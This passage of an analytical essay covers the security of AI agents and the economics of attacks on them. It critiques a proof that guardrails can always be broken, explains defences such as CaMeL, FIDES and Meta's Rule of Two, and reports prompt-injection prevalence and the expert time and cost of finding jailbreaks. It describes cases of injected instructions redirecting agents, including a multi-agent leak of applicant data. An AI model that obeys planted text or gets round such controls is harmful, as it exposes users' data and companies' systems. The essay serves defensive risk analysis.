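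Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement about forbidden prompts only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He shows that for every checker there is a true statement it can't verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. In its announcement, NIST restated this as a practical prediction that there will always be a way to make a model disregard its rules, if someone can find it.

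The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's argument. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a large fixed number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces another, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

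Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the whole program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so a reliable checker can never verify such a statement once n is large enough.

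The unverifiable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can correctly block the prompt without determining that length, so it doesn't follow that some harmful prompt gets through.

An assistant that answers only 50 approved questions, all harmless, and rejects everything else confirms this. Its filter is a finite guardrail that no harmful prompt can pass, even though it can't verify some truths about program lengths. Vassilev could object that such an assistant would be of little use, but his theorem doesn't require it to be useful. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the filter to accept a varied supply of innocent prompts.

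Deployed models, unlike the ideal case, accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a table could list the right decision for every prompt, though Vassilev correctly observes that nobody has the resources to test them all. He gives a separate theorem for this case, but its proof has a further weakness. If short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, the statement about program length is false. The proof then counts the checker's failure to verify that false statement as satisfying the theorem, but this failure does not show that the checker misses any true statement.

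Of the three claims, Vassilev argues only that attacks exist, and his proof doesn't establish even that for harmful prompts. The proof contains no success rates, and he acknowledges that it doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack. The experiments in which people broke nearly every published defence they tried are much better evidence that deployed models remain vulnerable. They also support his advice to make attacks take more resources than they are worth by searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

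### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Certified robustness gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Researchers developed it mainly for programs that classify images, since changes too small for a person to notice can make them mistake one object for another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a widely used result about randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters which noisy copies are likely, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

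For a choice between two answers, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that p is at least about 99.7%, and Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 2.75. With σ = 0.5, R is about 1.37. The rule of three is reliable here because the defender chooses the noise at random and the attacker can't influence it.

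The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, which each range from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of 1.37 spread evenly over all of them would alter each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps a screen can show. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Using a hundred times as many noisy copies would raise R only to about 2.0.

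A guarantee for text usually covers attacks that change up to a set number of words or tokens, because text, unlike images, has no brightness that an attacker can adjust slightly. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a simple guarantee of this kind in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Suppose a filter recognises a certain hostile message, and an attacker tries to confuse it by adding up to 20 words at the end. The defender can run the filter on the full message, then on versions with the last 1 to 20 words removed. One of these 21 versions is the original hostile message, so the filter is certain to catch it. However, the defender has to run 21 checks on each message and may get up to 21 times as many false alarms.

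The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a message's meaning has changed. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while two versions of the same request may have no words in common. An attacker who writes to the email assistant also doesn't have to start from a message that the filter blocks. If the filter wrongly accepts his message, a guarantee that small changes won't alter its answer doesn't help, because the filter will then accept all slightly changed versions of it too.

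### CaMeL: a plan that hostile text can't change

Other guarantees limit the harm that can result when a model is fooled. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside sources. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and elsewhere, extended this idea in CaMeL, a system whose name is short for "capabilities for machine learning".

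Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model receives the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with steps to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it.

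An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the step that extracts the details, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answers as variables. The privileged model never reads those answers. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to forward all the user's mail, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding mail.

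This division alone would not be enough, because a prompt injection can still alter the value of a variable (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the system would then send the document to the wrong person even though the plan was correct. The interpreter therefore attaches labels to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.

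Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. A rule might allow the assistant to send the document only to an address that the user already trusts. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter would look it up in the user's trusted contacts and, if it wasn't there, ask the user to approve it. No model takes part in this check, so persuasive wording in the notes can't change the outcome.

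*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee. An agent has "control-flow integrity" if everything it does follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Text from outside may influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new branch. An agent is secure in CaMeL's sense if it has control-flow integrity and also enforces the security rules every time it uses a tool.

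### Results and costs

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks, such as banking, while reading material that may contain injections. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL as much more secure on the benchmark than defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's instructions, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

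*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a larger drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its security rules turned on. The comparison covers one group of tasks, and the result would depend on the rules, but it suggests that a modest drop in completed tasks from the two-model design alone may become a large one once a company enforces rules about data.

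Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the material it is planning for. If a user asks the email assistant to do whatever a colleague's latest message requests, the right steps depend on the message, and CaMeL is designed to stop messages from determining the steps. Other restrictive designs have the same drawback. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison describes a collection of designs intended to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

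A guarantee for one agent also may not hold for several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional security rules: one coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

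To prevent this, the researchers made agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels. On their own extension of AgentDojo, 12.9% of test attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channels. The added protection reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the most capable models. A developer who saw only the 0.2% might have assumed that the guarantee held for the whole system, but an attacker who knew about the gap could have targeted it.

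Garby, Gordon and Sands found flaws in CaMeL's label tracking even for a single agent. The interpreter labels only what happens on the branch a program takes, but a step the program skips can also reveal a secret. When a plan fails, software outside the tracked part tries again, so an attacker who can observe whether the interpreter blocked each attempt could learn a secret piece by piece. CaMeL's designers hadn't proved its tracking correct, and they called such a proof a crucial direction for further work.

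Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved a main theorem about it: roughly, information an agent should keep separate can't affect the results, except through whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the software that actually runs the agent. An agent written in this language, with its rules always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Attacks can succeed despite the theorem because it guarantees that labels spread correctly, but a programmer can still write rules that permit something the benchmark counts as harmful.

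### Restricting combinations of abilities

A company can also reduce its risk by limiting an agent's abilities. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, text from strangers that reaches the model, and a route for sending the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, and says the vendors nearly always fixed the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the route out.

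Users can reopen that route when they connect tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files, another may bring in text from strangers, and a third may request web pages. A request alone can send information to whoever runs the page. No supplier controls the combination, even if each has secured its own product.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

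The email company could apply the rule by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless someone approves the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session if this interrupts the path of an attack. For example, an agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

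Meta's third property includes changing things as well as sending information, so the rule covers more than theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison at first praised it for this reason. He then noticed that Meta's diagram wrongly marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as safe. In a comment posted as simonw, he wrote that this pair can do harm even without private data. For example, an assistant that handles public enquiries and can edit the company's calendar could obey a stranger's message and cancel every appointment. This is consistent with Fogel's report of attacks that need only two of the three properties in the trifecta, whereas theft requires all three.

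Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results such as misinformation in an answer. The Rule of Two is therefore useful for finding dangerous designs, but satisfying it doesn't prove that a design is safe.

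### What the guarantees leave open

If CaMeL's software works correctly, its rules are right and the user approves nothing by mistake, hostile text in an email can't cause an action that the plan and the rules forbid, however cleverly the attacker words it. The chance of that failure is then zero, which is lower than the chance of guessing a wallet key. In Ord and colleagues' formula, all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one of these assumptions is false.

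Mistaken rules are probably the most common way for that to happen. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and update the rules, and that users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. Most testers in the Claude Code study let a dangerous command through, which suggests this weakness is serious. A list of trusted recipients can also be too broad. If it includes every supplier the email company has ever paid, an injection could send a contract to the wrong supplier without breaking a rule.

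Misleading content can still do harm beyond making a summary false. If the plan is to schedule a payment once a supplier confirms delivery, a false confirmation can trigger the payment. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this harm, because the user authorised each step.

CaMeL also does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted. When a user asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous substance, the answer itself is harmful, and the chatbot may not use any tool that a rule could block. Developers therefore still depend on training and safety classifiers to prevent harmful answers, although a company can protect its email assistant much more firmly against planted instructions.

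### How far companies use these designs

By 2026 many researchers favoured rules outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent work has converged on this strategy, and name CaMeL and four other systems.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could switch on one of the four, FIDES, in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report that contains a hidden instruction to publish a password file. Even if the model obeys and opens the file, FIDES labels the contents private and blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment.

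By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model process it. The rules still apply if developers turn this off and give the main model the full text. But once an untrusted message enters the main model's context, the software labels the rest of the session untrusted unless someone removes the message. An email assistant that read one message from a stranger could then lose access to every tool that accepts only trusted input.

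Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental, opt-in feature. It wrote that most agents in production relied on defensive instructions to the model or on improvised lists of permitted actions, but it gave no figures and had a product to promote. Still, FIDES's experimental status supports the view that protection of this kind was not yet standard.

Simpler restrictions, such as the fixed limits on network requests in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, have reached ordinary users sooner. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends the same principle more widely. It advises companies to assume that outside content may be hostile, to prevent it from authorising consequential actions on its own, and to enforce limits that still work when the agent is mistaken. The guide does not show how many companies follow this advice.

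A company that adopts such software can still configure it unsafely. The May release of FIDES treated unlabeled tools as trusted and public by default. If the email company connected a new inbox and forgot to label it, the software would trust every stranger's message. Microsoft asked developers whether it should reverse this default. A forgotten label would then block legitimate work instead.

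## From the probability of success to expected harm

To estimate how much it stands to lose from attacks, a company needs to know the attack success rate, the number of attempts, and the loss from each success. Testing the assistant can measure only the success rate.

Suppose, with new invented figures, that the company's email assistant reads two million outside documents a year. One in 10,000 is hostile, 1% of the hostile ones succeed, and a success costs $20,000 on average. The expected harm is then

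2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1% × $20,000 = $40,000 a year.

The 200 hostile documents produce two successes a year on average. If the attacks are independent, about 14% of years will have no successes and about 5% will have five or more.

Security managers have long used a version of this calculation called annualised loss expectancy, which multiplies the cost of one incident by the expected number of incidents a year, here $20,000 by two. A newer method, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), splits the number of incidents into the frequency of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, here 200 and 1%. It then splits the frequency of attempts into how often an attacker comes across the system and how likely the attacker is to act on it. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy* is an industry standard for such terms. FAIR's users usually enter a range for each factor and simulate thousands of possible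 years.

Ranges are useful because errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose the share of hostile documents, the success rate and the cost could each be wrong by a factor of three. If all three errors were in the same direction, the true expected harm could be as low as $1,500 or as high as $1.1 million. If the errors were independent, a combined error of about a factor of seven would be more typical, or a range of about $6,000 to $270,000.

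The next table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $40,000 |
| Ten times as many hostile documents | 20 | $400,000 |
| Success rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.2 | $4,000 |
| 1 success in 100 costs $10 million | 2 | about $240,000 |

In the last row, a $10 million loss happens about once in 50 years, but it adds $200,000 a year to the expected harm, five times as much as all the ordinary losses together.

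### How often attackers try

The best public evidence on the number of attempts comes from searches of the web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of prompt injections and reviewed the matches by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The rate assumed in the illustration is twelve times as high.

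Few of these injections were attempts at theft. Site operators had placed about four fifths of them on their own pages. In a larger collection of about 15,300, which included results from two other search services, about 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The search could find only explicit text that resembled known injections, so it missed disguised attacks, most attacks in other languages, and pages that show injections only to AI agents. The true number is therefore higher.

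Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise affected pages, in 5,200 trials. Small models that received a page as plain text followed the injection in up to 8% of trials. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% where the input preserved the page's structure, which can reveal that an instruction is hidden. Following the injection could be as harmless as answering in German, and the trials didn't test whether an agent would take a damaging action.

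If the email company's documents resembled these pages, two million of them would contain about 16 injections. At a 1% success rate, one attack would succeed about every six years, and the company's expected harm would be about $3,200 a year. That estimate could be far too low, because an attacker can send an email to a chosen recipient, whereas a web page reaches only the agents that happen to read it. It could also be too high, because most of the injections couldn't have done $20,000 of damage.

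Attempts are probably becoming more common. In April 2026 Google reported that malicious injections in several snapshots of the same web archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, which would raise the $40,000 in the illustration to about $120,000. However, Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132, and three months of data is a short basis for predicting a year. The study found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Most injections seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

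### Why many weak systems go unattacked

Researchers have demonstrated much more damaging attacks than the ones Google found. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley studied a similar gap among ordinary internet users in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most people seem to escape harm each year, which they wouldn't if attackers always found the weakest point in their security. Their explanation is that a large-scale attacker needs a method that pays on average across everyone he tries it on. A dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

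Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the attacker's average gain over all his attacks, including the failures, and C is his cost per attack. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Finding victims can be expensive enough to make a working attack unprofitable. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. For comparison, Herley cites medical data in which a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

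Turning access into money is often harder than getting access. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice who will receive the money and send it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Someone who makes the email assistant forward a contract likewise gains nothing until he finds a buyer or another way to use it.

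The number of attempts therefore depends on both the defence and what a success is worth to the attacker. Suppose an attacker spends $5 on each hostile document, including the cost of choosing the company and selling what he steals, and makes $2,000 from a success (all figures here are invented). With a 1% success rate, he expects to make $20 for every $5 he spends. If a better defence reduces the rate to 0.2%, he expects only $4 and loses money by continuing. If the number of attempts stayed at 200, the company's expected harm would fall from $40,000 to $8,000, but if all its attackers had the same costs and gains, they would stop and the expected harm would fall to zero. If the company then lets the assistant approve payments, a success might be worth $20,000 to the attacker. He would then expect $40 per document even with the better defence, so he would have a reason to return.

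This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. Herley deals separately with those who want access itself, such as someone who wants a celebrity's password. He also accepts that if an attack cost nothing or the prize were unlimited, the condition would rule out no attacks, and the defender would again have to stop all of them.

### Whether cheap automation weakens the argument

Language models can do some of the work that used to make attacks unprofitable. In Herley's account, attacks that use knowledge of the target usually don't scale, because their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. But a program could search for the names of a million dogs for very little money, and it could also write a separate message for each target. In the illustration, if automation reduces the attacker's cost from $5 per document to 50 cents, his break-even success rate falls from 0.25%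 to 0.025%, so a defence that holds the rate at 0.2% no longer deters him.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early uses of AI to industrial-scale use. Google's study of web pages predicts that prompt injections will become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers are using their own agents to cut costs.

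Automation doesn't remove every obstacle, though. A thief who uses a language model to choose his victims still has to find accomplices whom the bank can't stop in time. More attackers also mean more competition for the same victims, and according to *Small World*, several attackers in a finite population together always extract less than one would alone. Herley also argues that if any attack were free, every target would be under attack continuously and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. The web was far from that point in October 2025, with injections on eight pages per million.

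The uniformity of AI systems may weaken Florêncio and Herley's argument more than automation does. An attacker has to research each dog owner separately, but a message that works on one copy of an email assistant may work on all the others.

### What it costs to break a model

Testers have directly measured part of the effort needed to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compared the expert time needed to find universal jailbreaks in two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes and the second more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. The team broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time it would take to find a new one.

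The time also varied widely with the subject. On one model the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes most of the progress to developers' spending on specific safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. His team had still broken every model it tested.

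A 2026 leaderboard from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, gives the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks against four commercial models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. Testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 in usage fees per jailbreak, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

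The $300 doesn't include the experts' time. The result for the other two models is also weaker than it looks, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks and describes its test as a minimum standard. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. Gleave was convinced for most of a decade that nobody could solve this problem, but he now thinks defenders can gain an advantage over people who want detailed, extended help with something harmful. Davies is more cautious because, in two years of testing, his team found better attacks each time the defenders improved.

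Vassilev, whose impossibility proof came up earlier, says in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* that the goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This condition is stricter than Herley's, because a government or a terrorist group may continue for as long as it can pay, whereas a thief stops when an attack costs more than it earns.

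At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $1,400 and three 40-hour weeks cost $24,000. The larger sum would put off many amateurs, but an organised criminal group could afford it. A universal jailbreak also needs to be found only once, so if its finders use it 1,000 times before the developer blocks it, the $24,000 comes to $24 per use. Against serious attackers, the most resistant models therefore seem to fall well short of Vassilev's goal, whereas breaking a wallet key on an ordinary computer takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which is beyond anyone's resources.

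Attackers can also switch to a model that is easier to break. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to such models. Stronger safeguards on one model may therefore reduce its misuse much more than they reduce misuse overall, unless the easier-to-break models can't provide the same help.

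### When attackers respond to the defence

Multiplying fixed probabilities works better for accidents than for attacks. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised US methods that rank terrorist risks by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. One objection is that the formula ignores correlations between these factors.

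Suppose that half of the 200 hostile documents come from amateurs, who succeed 0.2% of the time and do $5,000 of damage per success. The other half come from skilled attackers, who succeed 1.8% of the time and do $35,000 of damage per success. The simple averages are still 1% and $20,000, which give $40,000 a year. But the amateurs cause only $1,000 of expected harm and the skilled attackers cause $63,000, for a correct total of $64,000. The company can avoid this error by averaging the damage over successful attacks instead of over all attackers, if it has seen enough successes.

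An adversary who chooses targets creates such correlations deliberately. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts the three factors as a way to think about risk, but concludes that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. It explains that an intelligent adversary looks for targets where both the vulnerability and the consequences are high.

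Cox recommends working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. Suppose the company has a support mailbox, which receives 150 of the hostile documents, and a finance mailbox, which receives 50. It can afford either a filter that stops 90% of otherwise successful attacks on the support mailbox, or one that stops half of those on both mailboxes. The table gives the expected harm per year, with other figures as before.

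| Defence | Attackers don't react | Attackers move to the weaker mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter on support only | $13,000 | $40,000 |
| Weaker filter on both | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The strong filter is better if attacks keep their past frequencies. But once attackers notice it and send all their attacks to the finance mailbox, the company is no better off than it was without a filter.

Attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In an example from *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, which implies that the defender should protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he will learn it won't and switch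 to A. With the paper's assumed casualties, protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between A and B saves 576,000.

Someone who attacks an email assistant may be able to do this kind of research on their own copy of it. Suppose ten of the 200 hostile documents come from people who tested them first, and half of those succeed, while the other 190 still succeed 1% of the time. The company would expect 6.9 successful attacks a year instead of two, and its expected harm would rise from $40,000 to $138,000. A test that measures only the success rate of messages attackers haven't tried out first would not detect this increase.

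Research by attackers can also help the defender. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can test both plans in advance has a 28% chance of finding that neither would work, and he then has no reason to attack. A company might therefore discourage some attempts by publishing convincing evidence that attacks on its assistant fail.

Most injections on the web don't yet show this kind of adaptation. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and 65% of the affected pages had already contained injections a year earlier. Fixed probabilities approximate the risk from such static text reasonably well. They are least reliable for a skilled attacker who has chosen this company in particular, and who may cause most of the expected harm.

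### How little is known about losses

The $20,000 in the illustration is invented, and the company would have trouble replacing it with a measured average because there seem to be too few public records of financial losses from prompt injection to calculate one. In a sponsored article in SC Media in 2026, the security company Sophos wrote that the most widely cited examples were still demonstrations by researchers and that no well-known, company-wide disaster had yet happened. Sophos still recommended precautions against one, but its admission is useful because a security vendor has little reason to play down the threat.

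Companies often have no duty to publish a loss, and they may not notice an attack that left no trace in the assistant's answer. For jailbreaks, the harm from a successful attack also depends on how useful the answer is. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics could reduce its accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found that this loss of accuracy had almost disappeared in newer models. Estimates of harm based on older models may therefore be too low for current ones, even if the attack success rate is unchanged.

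Figures for cybercrime in general are not a safe substitute. Herley writes that widely circulated estimates of losses rest on bad statistics and are wrong by orders of magnitude. For example, if a survey of 1,000 companies is used to estimate losses for a million, one company that mistakenly reports a $50 million loss adds $50 billion to the national estimate.

### Losses with a heavy tail

Even accurate records can give a misleading average. In the version of the illustration where one success in 100 costs $10 million, the true average is about $120,000 per success. After five years the company will have seen about ten successes. There is a 90% chance that all ten cost $20,000, in which case the recorded average will be one-sixth of the true average. If one of them cost $10 million, the recorded average will be about $1 million. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 successes,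 or 150 years of records, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one $10 million loss.

Statisticians say that losses have a heavy tail when very large ones, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total. One model of a heavy tail is the power law

P(loss > x) = (m/x)ᵇ,

where m is the smallest loss and a smaller b means a heavier tail. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), found that b was about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach. When b is 1 or less, the formula has an infinite mean, so the average of a sample never settles down. With b at 0.7, collecting ten times as many incidents typically makes the largest one about 27 times as large and the average about 2.7 times as large.

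Real losses have some upper limit, but the average depends heavily on where that limit is. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000, b is 0.7, and no loss can exceed $10 million. Half of all losses are below $2,700, yet the average is about $50,000. If the limit is $100 million instead, the average roughly doubles to $103,000, although only about one loss in 600 exceeds $10 million. A company could record hundreds of losses below $10 million without learning which average is right.

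*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) later disputed the power law. It found that a lognormal distribution described the sizes of US data breaches, and that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over a decade. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, so the average of a large enough sample will be close to it, but a small sample can still miss most of the tail. Both studies counted lost records instead of money, and neither covered attacks on language models. So they give the email company a reason to expect a heavy tail, but not a value of b for its calculation.

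A loss large enough to end the company needs separate treatment, because the company can't make up for it in later years. Suppose it has $5 million in reserves, so a single $10 million loss would bankrupt it. The chance of such a loss is about 2% in any year and 18% over ten years. Another company that lost exactly $240,000 every year would have the same expected harm but could include the loss in its budget.

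Bankruptcy also shifts part of the harm from the owners to other people. If the owners can lose no more than the $5 million, large losses cost them an expected $100,000 a year, and the other $100,000 falls on creditors, customers and anyone else with a claim on the company. An owner who counts only his own losses therefore sees less reason to prevent the largest ones.

The company should therefore estimate its chance of ruin separately from its expected harm, since a defence can improve one much more than the other. Halving the attack success rate would reduce the expected harm from $240,000 to $120,000 a year but still leave a 1% annual chance of ruin. Suppose instead that a rule outside the model let the assistant open only one client's files at a time, which limited the damage from any successful attack to about $20,000. Attacks would succeed as often as before, but the expected harm would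 fall to $40,000 a year and no single attack could bankrupt the company.

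## What level of loss a business can accept

A company that has estimated its expected harm and its chance of ruin can respond to the risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by not using the email assistant, or by removing the ability that makes it dangerous. It can reduce the risk with filters and permissions. It can transfer part of the cost to an insurer or, by contract, to a supplier. It accepts whatever risk remains and pays for those losses itself. Most companies combine these responses. The email company might block the assistant from making payments, filter its mail, insure against a data breach, and pay for small mishaps out of its budget.

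A firm's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. A useful statement of risk appetite names amounts, periods and probabilities, because staff can't act on one like "we have a low appetite for AI risk". The email company's directors might allow expected losses of up to $50,000 a year, a 1% annual chance of losing more than $500,000, and no single loss above $2 million (all invented figures). If one successful attack in 100 costs $10 million, as in an earlier illustration, the assistant exceeds all three limits. If a rule outside the model caps every loss at about $20,000, the assistant stays within them.

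Many firms probably accept the risk without deciding to. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* cites McKinsey figures that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance. The governance figure depends heavily on what counts as governance. Still, a gap that wide suggests that many firms run AI systems whose risks nobody in authority has considered.

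### Why the best amount of fraud is not zero

Businesses that take card payments have accepted losses from attackers for decades. Fraud on UK-issued cards cost £594.9 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), or about 5.7p for every £100 spent, down from 8.4p in 2016. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) gives worldwide fraud losses of $33.41 billion on $51.92 trillion in card payments and withdrawals in 2024, which is about 6.4 cents per $100. Australia's rate in the 2025 financial year was slightly higher, at about 7.2 cents per $100, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

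Stricter checks could probably reduce these rates. European law requires strong customer authentication for many payments, which usually means a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this check. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of purchases people make abroad, but its size suggests that the check also reduces fraud.

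The finance writer Patrick McKenzie explains in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* why businesses don't apply the strictest checks available. In the United States, the bank that issued a stolen card usually refunds the cardholder and recovers the money from the payment processor, which recovers it from the shop. The shop therefore pays for most fraud, and it also decides how carefully to check its customers. Every check puts off some honest customers, and even an extra address field on an order form reduces the share of people who complete a purchase. If a shop insisted on meeting each customer in person, it would avoid most international fraud gangs but lose most of its customers.

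Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders a year, each for $100, and 500 of them are fraudulent. It makes $30 on a good order and loses $70 of goods on a fraudulent one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Check | Loss from fraud | Profit lost on honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
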